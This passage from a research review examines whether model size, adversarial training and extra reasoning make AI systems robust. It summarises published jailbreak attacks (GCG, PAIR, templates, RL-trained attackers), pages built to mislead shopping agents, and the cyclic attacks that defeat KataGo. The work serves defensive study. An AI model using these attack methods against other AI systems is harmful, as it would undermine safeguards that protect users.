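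These studies used different prompts and judges, which may explain part of the disagreement. The type of attack also matters. Across ten models with both modes, *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found that thinking tended to make answers to plain harmful requests less safe but usually helped when the attacker wrote the opening of the model's response. Under a strong attack of that kind, gpt-oss-120b complied 35.2% of the time in its fast mode and never in its slow one, so even the larger model needed to think to resist the attack reliably.

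Model size and reasoning effort work together more clearly in newer models, though the evidence comes from a test that doesn't involve jailbreaks. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests shopping agents on pages designed to steer them away from the best purchase. At low effort, the three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 chose correctly 0%, 11.7% and 51.7% of the time. High effort raised the largest model's score to 90.0%. All three sizes in the older GPT-5 family scored zero, so size helped only after something in the training changed. Reasoning had a much smaller effect in a public contest with real attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that it made Claude 3.7 Sonnet marginally more robust and barely helped o3-mini.

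### What the hypothesis predicts for text jailbreaks

If the hypothesis holds for text, extra reasoning should help most against jailbreaks made of familiar parts, such as a role-play written in a well-known code, and least against parts the model has rarely seen, such as the strings of odd tokens that gradient attacks produce. Adversarial training on those strings should then make later reasoning more effective, even against new combinations. Developers would still have to anticipate the parts of an attack, but not every way of combining them.

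No published study appears to have tested this by varying both adversarial training and reasoning effort on text jailbreaks. The evidence is indirect and mixed.

OpenAI's soft-token results are the hardest to reconcile with the hypothesis. Soft tokens can lie far from the vectors that represent real words, yet more reasoning usually helped against them without any adversarial training. Part of the explanation may be that those models could solve the arithmetic problem from the ordinary text around the soft tokens, whereas a model naming an object has to use the attacked image. But this can't explain the whole difference, because LLaVA could also have taken the ball's shape from the text, and stating the rule barely helped it.

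Extra reasoning isn't guaranteed to help against attacks made of familiar parts either. OpenAI's adaptive attacker rewrote forbidden requests in ordinary language, and Zaremba and colleagues found little evidence that more reasoning helped against it. For reasoning to help, the model also needs a rule that clearly covers the request, and that reasoning must be able to change the answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) casts doubt on whether it can. In four open models, a simple classifier could often predict from the model's internal state at the first thinking token whether it would refuse. Safety training changed how often the models refused but didn't make them deliberate noticeably more. If a model's answer is nearly settled before it starts reasoning, training may be producing resistance that the hypothesis attributes to reasoning.

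By contrast, *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) used only plain harmful requests to train models to reason about safety. The training lowered the success rates of several jailbreaks it hadn't included, but it worked less well on a collection of nearly 5,000 jailbreak tactics. The paper concludes that such training needs adversarial examples too. This fits the hypothesis, but the experiment varied the training and not the amount of reasoning.

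Researchers already have what they need for a direct test. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) hardened Phi-4-reasoning, an open text model, in two ways. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 97% of the time against the original model, 15.3% against one hardened version and never against the other. The version at 15.3% is more useful for the test because it still has failures that reasoning could fix. Researchers could run it and the original at several levels of reasoning effort, retrain the attacker at each level, and see which model's resistance improves more.

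## What happened when superhuman Go programs were defended in these ways?

Every defence made the Go program KataGo harder to beat by trickery, but newly trained attackers still beat every defended version. Go suits this kind of test because researchers can set the inference compute exactly and retrain the attacker against each defence. They also don't need a judge, because the game's result shows whether the attack worked.

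In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines. A player removes a group of the opponent's stones from the board by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo is a free program that plays far better than any human in ordinary games.

### How KataGo uses inference compute

KataGo combines a neural network with a search that the network guides. For any board position, the network gives a probability to each possible next move (the policy) and estimates the chance of winning (the value). Each visit of the search starts at the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position it hasn't examined yet. The network evaluates that position, and the search averages the result into its estimate for every move along the line. In the basic form of the method, the search chooses at each position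 $s$ the move $a$ with the highest

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the average value found so far after the move, $P$ is the policy's probability for it, $N$ counts visits, and $c$ sets how much the search explores. The search visits a move more if it has turned out well so far, or if the policy gives it a high probability but the search has rarely tried it.

Each visit runs the network about once without changing it, so visits are a form of inference compute. With no search, the network plays like a very strong human. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022).

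### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program only to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker therefore needed to run the network on any position, but did not need to see its weights. Training began against early versions of KataGo without search and moved on to stronger ones.

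The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game while KataGo was behind on points. The team blocked that trick with a fixed rule and repeated the training, which produced the cyclic attack. In this attack, the adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then surrounds KataGo's ring. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the group inside, but it doesn't. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

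The adversary, using 600 visits per move, won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It won 82% when KataGo used a million visits and 72% when KataGo used ten million, the highest level tested. Each of the last two results comes from only 50 games, so the difference between them could be chance. The ten-million-visit search also ran on 1,024 parallel threads, which makes each visit somewhat less useful. Still, KataGo lost most of its games at ten million visits per move, which is about 2,400 times as much search as 4,096 visits and takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

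The adversary is bad at Go and loses to amateurs. Its network has about a million parameters, compared with 47 million for the KataGo network it beat, and its training took about 14% as much compute as KataGo's. People can use its strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones, an enormous head start.

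Being superhuman on average didn't make KataGo robust. But these games don't isolate the effect of model size, because nobody attacked a series of KataGo networks that differed only in parameter count.

### Training on the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This mild adversarial training stopped the original adversary. By May 2023, it won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended network. The retrained adversary won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 17.5% when it used 100,000, still by capturing rings.

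In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) also attacked later versions of KataGo, which had more of this training. The original adversary's win rate had fallen to zero against these versions, but training it further with 8% as much compute as the defence had used raised the rate to 92%. The 92% apparently applies to a low search setting, since the best attack reported on these versions won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

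The developers patched those attacks too. One retrained adversary had won 65% of games at 4,096 visits against the version from December 2023. After the developers added its positions to the training data, it won 3% against the version from May 2024. Tseng and colleagues responded by training another adversary, which made KataGo build a larger, oblong ring. This adversary beat the patched version 75% of the time at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

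To anticipate new attacks, the team also ran nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, the defender trained until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving, and then the adversary trained against the new defender. About 18% of the defender's training games were against the adversary, and the rest were against itself. Each defender soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it had trained against, and kept beating the earlier ones.

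The final defender still lost to new attackers. An adversary trained against it after the last round won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Another adversary, which had never played the defenders from earlier rounds, won 81% at 512 visits using less than 5% of the defender's training compute.

Such percentages make the attacks look less compute-intensive than they were, because the comparison includes all the defender's training, even its ordinary Go training. Across the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders against them, so most of the compute went into finding new attacks rather than patching known ones. That is a problem for developers as well as attackers, because developers need new attacks to train on.

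The nine rounds of adversarial training made KataGo more robust. The best attack on the final version won 59% of games at 4,096 visits, compared with 97% against the undefended version. The final version was still superhuman but weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games against the undefended version. Wang and colleagues found that attacks needed more compute to achieve the same gain in win rate against a defended network, and they think much more adversarial training might eventually make successful attacks require too much compute.

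Human players need far less training to defend themselves. Someone who knows the attack can capture the group inside the ring in time, and the variations between adversaries make almost no difference. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the defences, one of KataGo's developers suggested that the program struggles because rings vary so much and are rare when it plays itself. They can differ in size, in the space they enclose, in how solidly they are connected and in how close the surrounding groups are to capture, which makes the number of combinations enormous. What KataGo learns about ordinary groups doesn't carry over well enough, so many flaws remain, and each adversary learns to exploit one or two of them.

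Similarly, training language models on attack text at the end of a prompt did not protect them against attack text at the front. In both cases, the network learned less from the training examples than a person would have.

### Changing the network

KataGo's network was convolutional, meaning that it processes the board by building up from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges a ring that stretches across the board. A transformer, the design behind language models, can relate distant parts of the board directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one to play Go from scratch. They estimated that it matched the best humans at about 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

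The original adversary had never played the transformer, yet it won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. As the transformer got stronger, it had become more vulnerable to the original adversary, and so had a convolutional network trained for comparison. The team enlarged the transformer from 4 layers to 8 and then 16 during training, and its vulnerability showed no sign of falling. They now suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program only faces an opponent that plays the same way and has the same weaknesses.

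A network that mixes the two designs has done better, though in an easier test. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers with a purely convolutional one. Both had learned from human games. Starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring, the original adversary beat the convolutional network 70.4% of the time and the mixed one 23.9%. But Ju and colleagues didn't retrain the adversary against the mixed network, and KataGo's defences failed once adversaries were retrained against them.

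Since these attacks, KataGo's training site has recorded larger networks in May 2024 and April 2026, and a transformer version followed later in 2026. AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, reports in its announcement *Transformers are here* that the transformer version misreads complicated fights less often. Nobody appears to have published a test of a retrained cyclic adversary against these networks. Go Magic's interview with KataGo's creator, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, includes circular groups among the things that Go programs still struggle with.

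### Why search stops some attacks and not others

More search always lowered the adversaries' win rates, but by very different amounts. The table gives results from Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues. The last column shows the average fall in the adversary's odds of winning each time KataGo's visits double, calculated from the win rates.

| Version of KataGo | Adversary | Win rate with less search | Win rate with more search | Fall in odds per doubling |
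|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Original | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million | 21% |
| December 2023 | Retrained | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 33% |
| May 2024 | Retrained, larger ring | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 19% |
| After nine rounds | Trained after the last round | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 16% |
| After nine rounds | "Atari" | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 79% |
| After nine rounds | "Stall" | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 | 83% |

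Giving the defender eight times as much search almost stopped the atari and stall attacks from working. The adversary trained after the last round still won 42% of its games against sixteen times as much search. The same defender faced all three attacks, so how well it resisted at a given amount of search depended heavily on the attack.

Tseng and colleagues compare these trends with how quickly extra search helps KataGo beat a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. Each defended program needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat its own copy. By that standard, none of the defences used inference compute efficiently.

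Search can fail because it depends on the network that has the blind spot. The policy determines which lines the search explores, and the value scores them. If the network rates a doomed ring as safe in almost every position the search reaches, averaging thousands of those ratings gives the same wrong answer. The estimate improves only when the search reaches positions where the network rates the ring as lost.

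Getting that far takes a lot of search, because the number of possible lines multiplies with every move. If a search tried three moves at each turn, 4,096 visits would cover every line to a depth of seven moves, and ten million visits only to a depth of fourteen. Real searches go deeper along lines that the policy rates highly, but a policy with the same blind spot may underrate the lines that reveal the danger.

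This explains why search worked better against a different attack, the gift attack. KataGo gave away two stones, apparently expecting to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbade the recapture. The adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply above about 1,000 visits. The developer who commented on *Beyond the Board* described the mistake as a blind spot only two or three moves long, which a modest search can overcome.

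In a cyclic attack, the deciding mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture. According to the research team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo stays confident many moves after its position has become hopeless. Pelrine exploited this when he beat the transformer at 65,536 visits. He made the groups around the ring hard to capture, so the program would have had to detect the danger early to escape.

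The atari attack also uses a ring, but it leaves many of the adversary's own stones open to capture. In the example Tseng and colleagues describe, KataGo could have saved itself by capturing one of those stones as late as the move before it lost the ring. The chance to escape so late may be why a moderate search was enough. The team has no settled explanation, and suggests that an adversary's starting point and amount of training may also matter.

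Attackers can train against much less search than the defender later uses. The adversary that won 42% of games at 65,536 visits had trained only against searches of up to 512 visits, 128 times fewer. A developer who raises inference compute after an attacker has finished training may therefore gain less than expected.

### How far does the comparison with reasoning go?

Wang and colleagues liken KataGo's search to methods in which a language model explores alternatives or reviews its own answers. Like KataGo, a reasoning model uses a single network to decide what to consider and to judge what it finds, so thinking for longer may not correct an error that affects both steps. The image experiments showed the same problem when the reasoning had to start from a wrong description.

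The comparison also suggests that reasoning should help most when a model can catch its mistake in a few steps, as in OpenAI's arithmetic exercise. A harmful request split into innocent-looking parts is more like a cyclic attack, because each part may look safe until the last.

Unlike KataGo, language models can use written rules. The rules of Go are built into KataGo's search, but it can't use advice such as "capture the group inside the ring first". A novice can follow that advice immediately, against every variation of the attack. A language model that knows a similar rule might recognise a new version of an attack without working through every consequence. The Go results therefore don't refute the finding that reasoning helps models apply clear rules to unfamiliar attacks. They do show that a clear goal isn't enough, because KataGo always had one and could still be beaten.

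Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness should be easier to achieve in Go than in most other settings. KataGo plays far better than people, and the attacker can only make legal moves. The game is also zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), so a good defence shouldn't require worse play. A chatbot, by contrast, has to accept almost any text and help honest users while refusing dishonest ones. Attackers can also interfere with a language model's reasoning, for example by prompting it to reason less, while KataGo's operator fixes the number of visits.

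That argument is persuasive about the attacker's options but less so about training. KataGo learned mostly from games against itself, in which rings almost never appeared, but language models learn from a huge range of human writing, so their blind spots may be less extreme, or at least different. The attackers in these experiments also had unlimited use of KataGo's network and years' worth of processor time, which few people attacking a commercial chatbot would have. Such people could still develop an attack on an open model and try it on a closed one, much as people have used cyclic attacks by hand against several other Go programs.

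## How much robustness does each lever buy per unit of compute?

Adversarial training has increased robustness to the attacks it covers far more per unit of compute than increasing model size has. It is not yet known how reasoning compute compares, because no study seems to have measured all three methods on the same scale.

### What each lever costs

Even the amounts of compute are awkward to compare, because adversarial training uses it mostly before deployment, reasoning uses it on each query, and a larger model uses more of it both in training and on each query.

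Take an illustrative model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. By the $6ND$ rule, pretraining takes $6\times10^{24}$ FLOP. Suppose the developer can spend another 0.1% of that, or $6\times10^{21}$ FLOP, on resisting jailbreaks. The money could go on adversarial training. It could also buy 2,000 extra reasoning tokens per query, at $4\times10^{14}$ FLOP each time, for 15 million queries. More generally, if adversarial training takes a fraction $f$ of the pretraining compute and the extra reasoning takes $T$ tokens, the two cost the same after

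$$Q=\frac{f\cdot 6ND}{2NT}=\frac{3fD}{T}\ \text{ queries.}$$

The number of parameters cancels out, so the break-even point depends only on the training data, the share spent on adversarial training and the length of the reasoning. A service with 15 million queries a day would break even after one day. After a year, the extra reasoning would have used about 37% as much compute as pretraining did. If the developer could identify the riskiest 1% of queries and use the extra reasoning only on those, the service would break even after 100 days.

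Doubling the number of parameters, with the same training data, would take another $6\times10^{24}$ FLOP of training compute, a thousand times the adversarial training budget. At 1,000 tokens per query, the larger model would also use an extra $3\times10^{21}$ FLOP a day for inference.

These calculations compare only compute, so they don't show whether 15 million longer answers give as much protection against attacks as one round of adversarial training. They also count every FLOP equally, although a model usually uses hardware less efficiently when it generates one token at a time than it does during training.

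*Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the study of text classifiers, also gives some evidence about how well size and adversarial training protect models. It compared them on film reviews, the task where size helped most. Raising pretraining compute about thirtyfold lowered GCG's success rate from 99% to 15%. Adversarial training lowered it from 95% to 2% and took less than 2% of the pretraining compute.

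That difference is huge, but the conditions favoured adversarial training. The models were trained against GCG and then attacked with GCG, and each had only one narrow task to protect. A chatbot has to resist many kinds of attack on many kinds of request, so the figure of 2% of pretraining compute doesn't predict how much it would need. A larger model is also better at everything else, so few developers would attribute all of its extra compute to security.

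### The offence-defence slope

Attackers can respond to a stronger defence by spending more themselves. Howe and colleagues found that they get a predictable return when they do. If $\rho$ is the success rate and $\kappa$ the attacker's compute, the results roughly follow

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=10^{b}\,\kappa^{a}.$$

When attacks rarely succeed, doubling the attacker's compute multiplies the success rate by about $2^a$. Attacks on larger models usually started with a lower success rate and had a smaller $a$, so each doubling helped the attacker less. Two exceptions were the task of comparing the lengths of two words and the BEAST attack on the junk email task.

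The team then worked out how much compute GCG needed to reach a fixed low success rate on a single input (5% in the early version of the study, 2% in the later one). They plotted this against adversarial training compute on log-log axes. The slope of the resulting line, $s$, is called the offence-defence slope. If the defender multiplies training compute by $m$, the attacker must multiply attack compute by $m^s$ to succeed as often as before.

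The team published the slopes as graphs without stating their values, so the slopes in this table are only illustrations.

| Slope | Attack compute if training doubles | If training rises 1,000-fold | Training increase needed to make attacks 1,000 times as expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1,000 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.8 | 1.7 times | 250 times | 5,600 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 32 times | 1 million times |

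With a slope below 1, attacks need more compute as the defender adds compute, but the increase is proportionally smaller than the defender's, so the attacker gains an advantage. Early results were mixed, with a slope below 1 on film reviews but close to 1 for the smaller models on junk email. In a talk at the time, Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, described the relationship as proportional, so that doubling the attacker's compute meant doubling the defender's (Gleave (2024), in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*). In the 2025 version of the study, which added the Qwen2.5 models, the slope was below 1 at every model size.

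The slope doesn't show how much compute each side already uses, and Gleave noted that defenders were using orders of magnitude more. A rough calculation supports this. Running GCG for 128 steps on a 300-token input takes the equivalent of about 17,000 forward passes, or roughly six millionths of a Pythia model's pretraining compute. Adversarial training at 0.5% of pretraining compute takes about 900 times as much. That training protects every input against every attacker, whereas the attack figure covers only one input, although someone looking for a single dangerous answer may need only one.

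Howe and colleagues point out that making an attack a hundred times as expensive does little to deter attackers if it used to cost one cent, but a great deal if it used to cost $10,000. They also suggest a natural ceiling on the price, the point at which an attacker would do just as well to train their own model without safeguards.

### Does growing the model tip the balance?

Increasing model size shifts the whole line upwards. Larger adversarially trained models took more compute to attack, even as a fraction of pretraining compute. A developer who scales up a model and its adversarial training together could therefore increase attackers' compute faster than their own, even though the slope for each model is below 1. Suppose a model ten times larger, with the same fraction of its compute spent on adversarial training, forces attackers to spend twice the fraction of pretraining compute they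 did before. Their compute then rises twentyfold while the defender's rises tenfold. Howe and colleagues think this effect might give defenders the advantage in the long run. Gleave was less hopeful in 2024, arguing that bigger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable to exploit, so the balance stays about the same.

Another reason for doubt is that every Pythia model trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so pretraining compute and the compute for one attack step both grew in proportion to the number of parameters. Developers normally add training data as they enlarge a model. With ten times the parameters and ten times the data, pretraining compute rises a hundredfold, while the compute for each attack step rises only tenfold. In the example above, the attacker's compute would then rise twentyfold and the defender's a hundredfold, unless the extra data itself made the model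 more robust.

The lines are also an unreliable basis for long forecasts. The largest models had about 12 billion parameters, most results came from a few training runs, and the team had to interpolate between the attack strengths it tested. Every point on the main graphs depends on GCG, the attack used in training. A more efficient attack would lower the line at once, and the slope can't be used to predict that. It seems safe to conclude that attackers could keep up with adversarial training in these experiments, but not to project how much a defence a thousand times larger would achieve.

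### What scaling laws for image models projected

Researchers have studied adversarial training for longer in image classifiers, mainly using CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs with ten labels such as "frog" and "truck". The attacker may change each pixel by up to 8 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best accuracy under such attacks rose from 44% to 71% in about six years, often through very large models that industrial laboratories trained at great expense. The paper's scaling laws suggested that further compute would improve results less in adversarial training than in ordinary training.

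Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how far compute could take the method. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million computer-generated images. Finding an attack on each image takes ten steps, which makes a step of adversarial training nine times as expensive as an ordinary one. They fitted the loss under attack with

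$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E.$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. $E$ is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. The team let $B$ and $E$ vary with the quality of the generated images, because the network learns more from realistic images.

The fits also show how to split training compute between network size and data. With good images, the best use of ten times as much compute was a network about 3.6 times larger and a training set about 2.7 times larger. With the poorest images, more of the compute should go into size, because extra data adds less. Earlier record-holding models were far from the best split. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous record with 20% less training compute. With the same training compute as the previous record, they beat it by one percentage point using a network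 a third of the size. The smaller network also needs less compute each time it classifies an image.

Their best model, which sorts small images into ten categories, reached 74% after more than $10^{21}$ FLOP of training. People score about 90% on these attacked images, and the team projected that matching them would take roughly $10^{30}$ FLOP, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best GPUs of the time. That is about 170,000 times the pretraining compute of the illustrative 100-billion-parameter language model. People don't score 100% because some attacks alter an image so much that its original label no longer fits. The 90% figure comes from a small study, but the scaling laws predicted a plateau at about the same level.

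The projection extrapolates nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest training run, so the exact figure is unreliable. It also assumes 2024 training methods and an unlimited supply of perfect images. Bartoldson and colleagues used it mainly to argue that progress would require better algorithms and network designs, and it supports that argument even if it is off by a factor of a thousand.

Scaling up helped more on ImageNet, a harder set of photographs with 1,000 labels. Zaremba and colleagues report that Zeyu Wang and others trained a model with about a billion parameters on some 5 billion examples in 2024. It was 71% accurate under attack, more than ten percentage points better than earlier work, and 83.9% accurate on unaltered images. The attacker could change each pixel only half as much as on CIFAR-10, so the scores on the two tests aren't comparable.

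These laws are a weak basis for predicting jailbreak robustness, but they are a reason for caution about how much extra compute will help. Returns to compute diminished even with a fixed limit on pixel changes, which has no counterpart in language. However, these classifiers do the same small amount of computation for every image, so the laws don't cover models that can also think for longer.

### Measuring jailbreaks by the attacker's compute

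The framework that Ehghaghi and colleagues published in June 2026 comes closest to a common scale for jailbreaks. It is based on the work factor, a term from computer security for the amount of computation needed to break a system. A success rate after ten attempts doesn't measure this, because ten steps of one attack can take many times more compute than ten steps of another.

For each number of attack steps $\lambda$, the team recorded the share of requests broken so far, $R(\lambda)$, and the average compute spent per request, $\bar{C}(\lambda)$. Plotting one against the other gives a risk-compute curve. The main summary figure is the compute at which half of the requests have been broken:

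$$C_{@0.5}=\min_{\lambda}\big\{\bar{C}(\lambda): R(\lambda)\ge 0.5\big\}.$$

The FLOP count covers every model involved, including the target, any model that writes the attacks, and the judge. The table gives results in TFLOP (trillions of FLOP). "Not reached" means the attack succeeded on fewer than half of the requests within ten steps.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3 8B, pretraining only | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
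| after imitating example answers | Not reached | Not reached | 52.4 |
| after learning from preferred answers | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B with safety reinforcement learning | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

Training on example answers made Tulu3 much harder to attack. The two later training stages used more compute but halved the effort needed for a successful template attack. Extra training compute therefore doesn't make a model more robust by itself, and can make it less robust if the training is aimed at something else.

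Even reinforcement learning for safety made Qwen3-4B easier to break with GCG, whose success rate within ten steps rose from 36% to 67%, though PAIR and template attacks needed somewhat more compute than before. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained attacks in natural language but nothing like GCG's strings. The compute needed for a template attack on the safety-trained model also varied about fivefold with the type of harm. Harassment took the most and cybercrime the least, so an average would overstate the protection against cybercrime, where it may matter more.

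In absolute terms, none of these attacks takes much compute. GCG used about 504 TFLOP per request to jailbreak the final Tulu3 model on half of the requests, about a quarter more than the 400 TFLOP that the illustrative language model would use for 2,000 extra reasoning tokens. Running ten steps of GCG on 200 requests took between three and ten hours on one graphics processor, or one to three minutes per request.

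Comparing levers with this framework takes some care because it counts the compute used by its judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that reads every answer. By the framework's formulas, judging an answer takes far more compute than a 0.5-billion-parameter target needs to write one. This helps to explain why the compute needed for templates seemed to grow less than threefold between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models. Much of that compute was a fixed amount for judging, which wouldn't be needed if a person read the answers.

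Reasoning would cause a bigger distortion. The framework includes the compute used to run the target in the attacker's total, so a model that reasoned for ten times as long would seem to take more compute to break even if every attack still worked. On a commercial service, the developer would supply that extra compute. The published results avoid this problem because the main experiments didn't vary reasoning effort. Anyone who adds reasoning to the framework would have to count the attacker's own compute separately.

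### Exchanging training for inference

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) measures the trade-off between training and inference compute, though for playing strength rather than robustness. Andy Jones trained programs to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. With ten times as much training compute, a program could reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth as much search during play.

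A developer can use such a rate to decide whether to add training or search. Raising training compute tenfold adds nine times the original training compute and cuts search compute by fourteen fifteenths. It therefore reduces total compute if the program would otherwise use more than about 9.6 times the original training compute on search over its lifetime. Developers should favor more search for a program that will play a few games and more training for one that will play millions.

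We have no comparable exchange rate for robustness, and a single rate may not cover every case. KataGo became superhuman at Go without becoming hard to trick, and extra search protected it much better against some attacks than others. An exchange rate for jailbreaks would probably also depend on the attack, and on how clearly the rules cover the request.

Existing experiments vary only one or two of the levers at a time. For example, Howe and colleagues varied size and adversarial training in classifiers, and *Get RICH or Die Scaling* varied adversarial training and inference compute.

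A study of all three levers could start with one family of open reasoning models in three sizes, all with the same safety training. Researchers would adversarially train copies of each model with 0, 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% of its pretraining compute, then run every copy at four levels of reasoning effort. Each of the 48 combinations would face a new adaptive attacker with the same compute budget, as well as a type of attack left out of the adversarial training. The attacker shouldn't see the reasoning, since Wu and colleagues found that exposing it can reverse the benefit of thinking for longer. The test would also need harmless requests, so that a model couldn't do well by refusing everything, and separate sets of requests forbidden by clear rules and by vague ones.

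The defender's total bill for each combination would be

$$C_{\text{total}}=6ND+C_{\text{adv}}+2NTQ,$$

where $C_{\text{adv}}$ is the compute for adversarial training, $T$ is now the total number of tokens per query, and $Q$ is the number of queries the model answers before its replacement. For any value of $Q$, researchers could then find the cheapest combination that keeps the attack success rate below, say, 1%. Reasoning should look best for a model with few users and adversarial training for one with many, unless one of them can't reach 1% at any price. Most of the experiment's own compute would probably go on the attackers, as it did in the nine rounds of attack and defence in Go.

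## Is there a proof that robustness needs more parameters?

Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that one kind of robustness needs more parameters. Fitting noisy data smoothly takes many more parameters than merely fitting it. The theorem doesn't show that a large model will be smooth, and it has little bearing on jailbreaks.

Smoothness here means a small Lipschitz constant, which is the most that a function's output can change per unit change in its input:

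$$\operatorname{Lip}(f)=\sup_{x\neq x'}\frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

If the constant is 1, an attacker who moves the input by 0.01 can move the output by at most 0.01. If it is 1,000, the same change could move the output by 10, which is more than enough to turn a −1 into a +1.

Suppose a model with $p$ parameters learns from $n$ examples, each made up of $d$ numbers, with noisy labels between −1 and 1. Let $\sigma^2$ be the noise level, the average squared error that even the best possible predictor would make. If the model's training error is below the noise level by some margin $\epsilon$, then with high probability

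$$\operatorname{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. For a fixed margin and noise level, the Lipschitz constant is therefore at least of order $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

With a million examples of a thousand dimensions each, $nd$ is $10^9$. A million parameters should be about enough to fit the data, by the usual rule that $n$ equations need $n$ unknowns, but the bound is then $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 32. Lowering the bound to 1 takes a billion parameters, $d$ times as many.

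About that many parameters are also enough for a smooth fit. Random points in a high-dimensional space lie far apart, so a function can have a separate smooth bump of the right height around each training point. Storing the points and their labels takes $n(d+1)$ numbers, or about a billion in this example. Ordinary training may not find such a fit, however.

### Why a small model has to be steep

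The proof works by counting functions. In a simplified version, each label is randomly +1 or −1, and the model has to fit all of them exactly.

1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant $L$ before looking at the data. In high dimensions, a smooth function is almost constant across nearly all inputs, so it can't take both values often. At least one of them has a probability below about $e^{-d/L^2}$.
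2. About half of the training points need that rare value. The chance that this function fits all $n$ points is therefore at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.
3. If there are $N$ candidate functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most $N$ times as large.
4. A model with $p$ parameters can represent about $e^{p}$ noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The chance of a fit is then at most $e^{\,p-nd/L^2}$, which is negligible unless $L$ is at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

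With a million parameters and $L=1$, the exponent is a million minus a billion, so a fit is practically impossible. The two terms are equal when $L$ is about 32.

The proof doesn't depend on how the model is trained, so a better training method can't get around it. Bubeck and Sellke show that distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, improves the trade-off by at most a logarithmic factor in the size of the large model.

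### The assumptions

The proof requires the labels to be partly random, because data without noise might follow a smooth rule that a small model can represent. The model must also fit the data better than the noise level, which means memorising some of the noise. The bound doesn't apply if a developer stops training before that point, and Bubeck and Sellke point to experiments in which early stopping helped adversarially trained models.

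Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, show more directly why memorising noise is dangerous. With enough data, most inputs have a mislabelled training example close by. A model that has memorised the wrong label is wrong at that point, so an attacker only has to move the input there. Their guarantee holds for any bounded data distribution, but it can require an impractically large amount of data. A simple calculation for MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, gives more than $10^{784}$ examples, while experiments show the effect with 50,000. They also found that labelling mistakes made by people do less damage than the same number of random ones.

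Step 1 of the proof requires the inputs to satisfy a condition called isoperimetry. Roughly, any smooth function of the input must stay close to its average value for almost all inputs, and more closely as the dimension grows. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere satisfy the condition, as do points drawn from a high-dimensional bell curve, and the theorem allows mixtures of such distributions. Nobody has established that photographs or prompts meet this requirement.

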